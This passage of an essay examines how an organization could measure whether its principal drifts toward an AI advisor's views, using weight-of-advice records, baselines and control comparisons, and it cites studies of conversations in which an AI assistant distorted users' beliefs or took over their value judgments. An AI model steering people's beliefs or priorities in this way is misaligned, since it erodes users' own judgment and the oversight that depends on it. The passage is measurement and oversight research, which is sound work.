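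That division of labour matches the distinction between the director's 20 points and 30 points, but the experiments raise a doubt about it. Having a human decide about values protects those values only if the human's priorities don't drift while the AI system advises on everything else.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from real use in *Who's in Charge?*. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, or lead users to delegate value judgments or act against their own values. The most common severe type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Among conversations that users had rated, milder and severe cases together became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Users rated these cases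 more favourably than average.

Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowerment only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. They also argue that small instances compound, because someone who acts on a distorted judgment ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion. This resembles the premise that each revised view becomes the next starting point. But they rated single conversations, so they can't tell from their data whether this compounding happens. Most of the troubling cases also involved personal matters such as relationships, not running organizations.

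### Tracking a real principal

An organization could use the judge-advisor method to find out whether its principal is converging on its AI system's views. It would need four kinds of record:

1. Before the AI system gives any advice, the principal answers a fixed set of questions about facts and priorities, such as how to divide the budget. Someone outside the organization keeps the answers.
2. Before each briefing, the principal writes down a position on the coming decision, as a number or a probability where possible.
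3. After the briefing, the principal writes down a new position, and the file also includes the AI system's recommendation.
4. Every few months, the principal answers the original questions again without seeing the earlier answers.

The second and third records give a weight of advice for each decision. The organization could then check whether the weight is higher for decisions about priorities than for forecasts, and whether it falls after the system makes a mistake.

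Keeping these records would probably change the principal's behaviour. A principal who must write down a position first may become more independent, just as Schweickart's students gave advice less weight when they could see their own first estimate. That is a good reason to keep the records, but it makes them a poor guide to how principals behave without them. An organization could measure this effect by asking for a prior position on a random half of decisions and comparing how close the final positions are to the advice in each half.

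### When the weight of advice stops working

This method's main flaw is that it fails when influence is greatest. The table assumes that the charity director gives advice a constant weight of 0.39 and, like most people, writes down round numbers, here to the nearest 5%.

| Briefing | Actual view before | Actual view after | Recorded before | Recorded after | Recorded weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
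| 1 | 60.0% | 40.5% | 60% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 40.5% | 28.6% | 40% | 30% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 28.6% | 21.3% | 30% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 21.3% | 16.9% | 20% | 15% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 16.9% | 14.2% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| 6 | 14.2% | 12.6% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| 7 | 12.6% | 11.6% | 15% | 10% | 1 |
| 8 | 11.6% | 11.0% | 10% | 10% | Undefined |

At the fifth and sixth briefings, the director has already moved most of the way to the AI system's target and appears to ignore the system completely. An auditor who started then would see a director with firm opinions who happens to agree with the system. Real people would strengthen this impression, because they usually keep their own answer when advice is close to it.

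Ordinary inconsistency causes a similar problem. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues ran a control experiment with hidden repeats of the same task to estimate how much of people's revisions no model could predict. On a scale of 100, the unpredictable part was typically about 5 points in the colour task and 8 in the counting task. A random change of 5 points alters the measured weight on advice by about 0.13 when the advice is 40 points from the person's first estimate, but by 1 when it is 5 points away. Each time the distance halves, an auditor needs four times as many decisions to measure the weight equally well.

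Random changes can even make a principal who already agrees with the advisors appear to reject their advice. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues found a small number of negative weights, and suggest that some came from people whose answers were already very close to the group's average. Random variation was likely to move their next answer further from that average, and the formula counted this as movement away from the others.

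The remedy is to measure the change from the view the principal held before any advice. By the sixth briefing, the director's recorded position has moved from 60% to 15%, which is 90% of the way to the AI system's target, although the weight of advice for that briefing is 0. Glickman and Sharot could detect the change in their participants only because they had recorded 150 judgments before the AI system gave its first answer.

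A baseline shows that the principal has changed, but not why. A famine in another region or a new donor might have changed the director's priorities even without the AI system. The organization would need to compare the director with people who started with similar views and saw the same news but did not receive the system's advice. If the director's target fell by 45 points and the others' targets fell by 15, the 30-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the system's influence.

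Measuring deference would also require a baseline for the AI system. Many systems adapt to the people who use them, so the gap between the director and the system might close because the system moved toward the director rather than the reverse. The final records would show agreement and a weight of advice close to zero or undefined whether the director leads the organization or follows it.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that disempowerment is hard to measure because there is often no external reference point. One measure they suggest is the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. It would miss the charity director, who makes every decision personally. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that overreliance on AI is harder to detect in areas such as ethical judgment, where no benchmark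 shows which answers are correct.

For a principal's priorities, the nearest thing to a benchmark is what the principal wanted before the advice began.
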